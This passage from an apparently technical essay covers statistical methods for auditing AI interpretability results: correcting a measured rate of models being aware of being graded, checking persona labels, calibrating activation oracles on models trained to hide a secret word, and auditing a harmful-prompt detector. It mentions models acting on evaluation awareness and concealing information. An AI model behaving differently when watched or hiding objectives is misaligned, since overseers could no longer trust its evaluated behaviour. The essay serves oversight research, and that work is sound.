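$$q = ps + (1 - p)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the tools behind the system card's 24% detect 80% of the episodes in which the model is aware of being graded. If they also flag 10% of the other episodes, the true rate is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. If they flag 20% of the others, the true rate is under 7%. The same formula applies to the neuron estimate. If a judge gave the label "one main job" to 98% of the poles that have one and to 60% of those that don't, an observed 90% would mean a true share of 79%.

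To estimate *s* and *f*, researchers need cases where they know the answer. Such cases are hard to find for hidden awareness because, as Digital Applied reports, the models almost never put it into words. Researchers could tell a model in some episodes that it is being graded and check how often the tools detect its awareness, but awareness prompted by a hint might be easier to detect than awareness the model reaches by itself.

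The 24% also describes only one stratum. If these high-risk environments made up 5% of all training episodes, and the rate elsewhere were 1%, the overall rate would be 2.15%. Reporting the result as "a quarter of training episodes" would then overstate the rate more than tenfold.

*Neuron Persona Library* tested all 442,368 neurons, pushing each one up and down, so it has no sampling error for the question it addresses. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when one neuron in layer 7 was pushed up.

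But another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, supplied the labels, and according to the site, no human has checked them. Because personas are rare, even a low error rate matters. If Haiku wrongly gave the persona label to 1% of the remaining replies, it would add about 8,500 false personas, a quarter of the library. A person could estimate the share of correct labels to within 5 percentage points by reading 385 random library entries. Estimating how many personas Haiku missed would require a separate sample from the other 850,000 replies.

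The creators did check whether the replies were repeatable. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the batch, the set of inputs the computer processes together, was different. They reran 580 clear personas in three batch arrangements, and 536 reproduced. If those 580 were a random sample of clear personas, the 95% interval for the share that reproduces would be 90% to 94%, though less clear personas could be less stable. Small numerical differences can therefore change a network's output in practice, so a researcher who treats each result as a fixed value should also fix the software, the hardware and the batch.

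### Confidence in a single description

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain language. It can write "the secret word is moon" without indicating how likely that is to be right. Torrielli and colleagues tested five ways of assigning confidence levels to such answers.

They used 20 copies of each target model, each trained to give hints about one secret word without ever writing it. The oracle received the target's activations, but not its text, and had to name the word. With 100 prompts for each target and three wordings of the oracle's question, each method produced 6,000 answers per oracle. They ran the test with four oracles, based on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. Without the activations, no method could be right more than one time in twenty.

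A confidence score can be good in two different ways. It is well calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure sorts *n* answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in group *b*. An oracle that is right 40% of the time could get a perfect 0 by always reporting 40%, which would not help anybody to pick out the right answers. The second measure, separation, is therefore the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random incorrect one, where guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the range of results over the four oracles.

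| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53% to 65% | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22% to 43% | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22% to 43% | 0.04 to 0.26 | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22% to 43% | 0.07 to 0.43 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
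| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22% to 43% | 0.56 to 0.78 | 0.40 to 0.53 |

The confidence score an oracle writes is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. One oracle wrote "100" for essentially every answer and was right on 22% of them. Another wrote higher scores, on average, for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

Scoring the candidates works best, but it requires a list that contains the right answer, and that list is very informative by itself. On Qwen3-8B, only about 2% of the wrong written answers named any of the 20 words; the rest were mostly generic replies such as "secret" or "password". A written answer that named a candidate was therefore right about 97% of the time. An auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective has no such list, and has to use the agreement among sampled answers or the probability of the written answer.

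The test has 6,000 answers per method but only 20 words, and accuracy varies greatly between words. Measured by agreement among samples, the Qwen3-8B oracle was right on 83% of the answers about "moon", 12% of those about "rock", and 40% on average across all the words. If the 6,000 answers were independent, the 95% interval for that average would be 39% to 41%. If the 20 words are instead treated as a random sample of possible secrets, the interval is about 31% to 50%. The design effect is about 54, so the 6,000 answers are as informative about new secrets as roughly 110 independent answers.

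Torrielli and colleagues accounted for this when they compared methods. They resampled whole words, then words, prompts and questions together, and the main comparisons came out the same way in at least 98% of resamples. Their ranking of methods is therefore more trustworthy than any single accuracy figure. But their published intervals for calibration error and separation come from resampling the 6,000 answers individually, so they are probably too narrow for claims about other secrets.

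Differences between words also affect whether a calibration carries over to new words. A researcher can use labelled answers to fit a curve that converts raw scores into better confidences. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the calibration error for the probability of the written answer from 0.26 to 0.02 when the fitting and test answers came from the same 20 words. When the researchers fitted the curve on ten words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 0.17 to 0.13. For agreement among samples, the error rose from 0.06 to 0.09. The curves carried over much better on Qwen3.6-27B, but each of these results comes from only one split of the words.

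Confidences that were well calibrated in testing may still give the wrong error rate for a new population. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 descriptions with an average confidence of 80%. It should expect 2,000 errors only if the calibration holds for these descriptions, which may come from different models and questions than the ones used to test it. The laboratory can check by verifying a random sample. If 280 of 400 sampled descriptions are correct and their average confidence is also 80%, the confidences are about 10 points too high, and the corrected estimate of accuracy for all 10,000 is 70%. This is the difference estimator again, with confidences in place of attribution patching. The count of correct descriptions in the sample is enough to give a 95% interval of 65% to 74%, whatever the quality of the oracle.

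This check requires someone to know which descriptions are correct. In the secret-word task, the researchers know because they planted the words. When an oracle describes a model's ordinary reasoning, there may be no answer to compare the description with.

### A complete audit of one detector

A claim about a detector is easier to check, because people can read the prompts and decide whether the detector was right. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons in open models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

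Suppose an auditor wants to test a detector of this kind on a month of real prompts, with a budget of 20,000 forward passes. The detector flags a prompt if one feature's activation exceeds a threshold on any token. The auditor hopes to show that the detector misses no more than 30% of harmful prompts.

The auditor uses the first 2,000 passes for development, drawing one prompt for each. With these prompts, the auditor chooses the feature and the threshold, writes a rule for what counts as harmful, and guesses how common harmful prompts are. The auditor then removes these prompts from the file and can no longer change the detector or the rule. The remaining million prompts are the population.

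Harmful prompts are rare, so a simple random sample would spend most of the budget on harmless ones. A small language model, whose runs don't count towards the budget, scores every prompt in the file for likely harm. The auditor uses the scores to divide the file into three strata and draws 18,000 prompts, with replacement so that exact binomial limits apply. The draws are divided among the strata in a way close to Neyman allocation, with some extra for the low-scoring stratum because it could contain unexpected failures.

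Each draw takes one forward pass. Two people also label each prompt without seeing the detector's output. At a minute per prompt, labeling would take each person 300 hours, so it would probably cost far more than the computing. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Score from small model | Prompts in file | Draws | Harmful, missed | Harmful, caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 900 | 200 |
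| Middle | 90,000 | 6,000 | 36 | 84 | 180 |
| Low | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

The sample contains 1,122 harmful prompts, compared with about 126 in a simple random sample of the same size. To correct for the oversampling, the auditor counts each draw from the high stratum as 5 prompts, each from the middle stratum as 15, and each from the low stratum as 90.

The stopping rule allows two looks, one after half the draws in each stratum and one at the end. At each look, the auditor calculates an upper limit on the number of missed prompts and a lower limit on the number caught, separately for each stratum. Two looks, three strata and two limits make 12 calculations, so each may have an error rate of 5% / 12, or about 0.42%. If the first look already shows a miss rate of no more than 30%, the auditor stops. The auditor can also give up at any time without affecting the guarantee, as long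 as the report then makes no claim about the 30% target. (A confidence sequence would allow a look after every prompt.)

If the first half of the draws had produced half of these counts, the limit on the miss rate would have been above 35%, and the auditor would have continued. The final results, with limits rounded to the cautious side, are:

| Score from small model | Missed, estimate | Missed, upper limit | Caught, estimate | Caught, lower limit |
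|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 650 | 4,500 | 4,200 |
| Middle | 540 | 830 | 1,260 | 920 |
| Low | 90 | 690 | 90 | 0 |
| Total | 1,130 | 2,170 | 5,850 | 5,120 |

The estimated miss rate is 1,130 / 6,980, or 16%. The upper limit combines the largest plausible number of misses with the smallest plausible number of catches, which gives 2,170 / 7,290, or just under 30%. The gap between the estimate and the limit is wide partly because the method assumes the worst in every stratum at once. The low stratum also adds a lot of uncertainty, since a single missed prompt in 10,000 draws is compatible with almost 700 in the file.

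Labelling mistakes matter most in the low stratum. If the labellers wrongly marked one harmless prompt in 1,000 as harmful, they would add about ten false cases there, and each would count as 90. The auditor should therefore ask a third person to check every prompt from this stratum that anybody marks as harmful.

The auditor also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that flagged every prompt would miss nothing. The file contains an estimated 5,500 false alarms. With a separate 5% error rate divided among the six combinations of three strata and two looks, the upper limits for the strata add up to about 7,400 false alarms, or 0.74% of all prompts.

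The same sample also provides a baseline that requires no further computation. Flagging every prompt in the high stratum, without using the feature, would catch about 5,000 harmful prompts with 5,000 false alarms and miss 28% of all harmful prompts. The feature misses an estimated 16% with slightly more false alarms, so it seems to provide some information that the small model doesn't. Given Shone and Dunlap's findings, a classifier trained on labelled examples would be harder to beat.

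The auditor may then write: "In this file of one million prompts from November 2026, the detector missed at most 30% of the prompts that our labellers marked harmful under the attached rule, and raised false alarms on at most 0.8% of all prompts. We fixed the detector before drawing the sample, and each limit comes from a procedure that is wrong at most one time in twenty."
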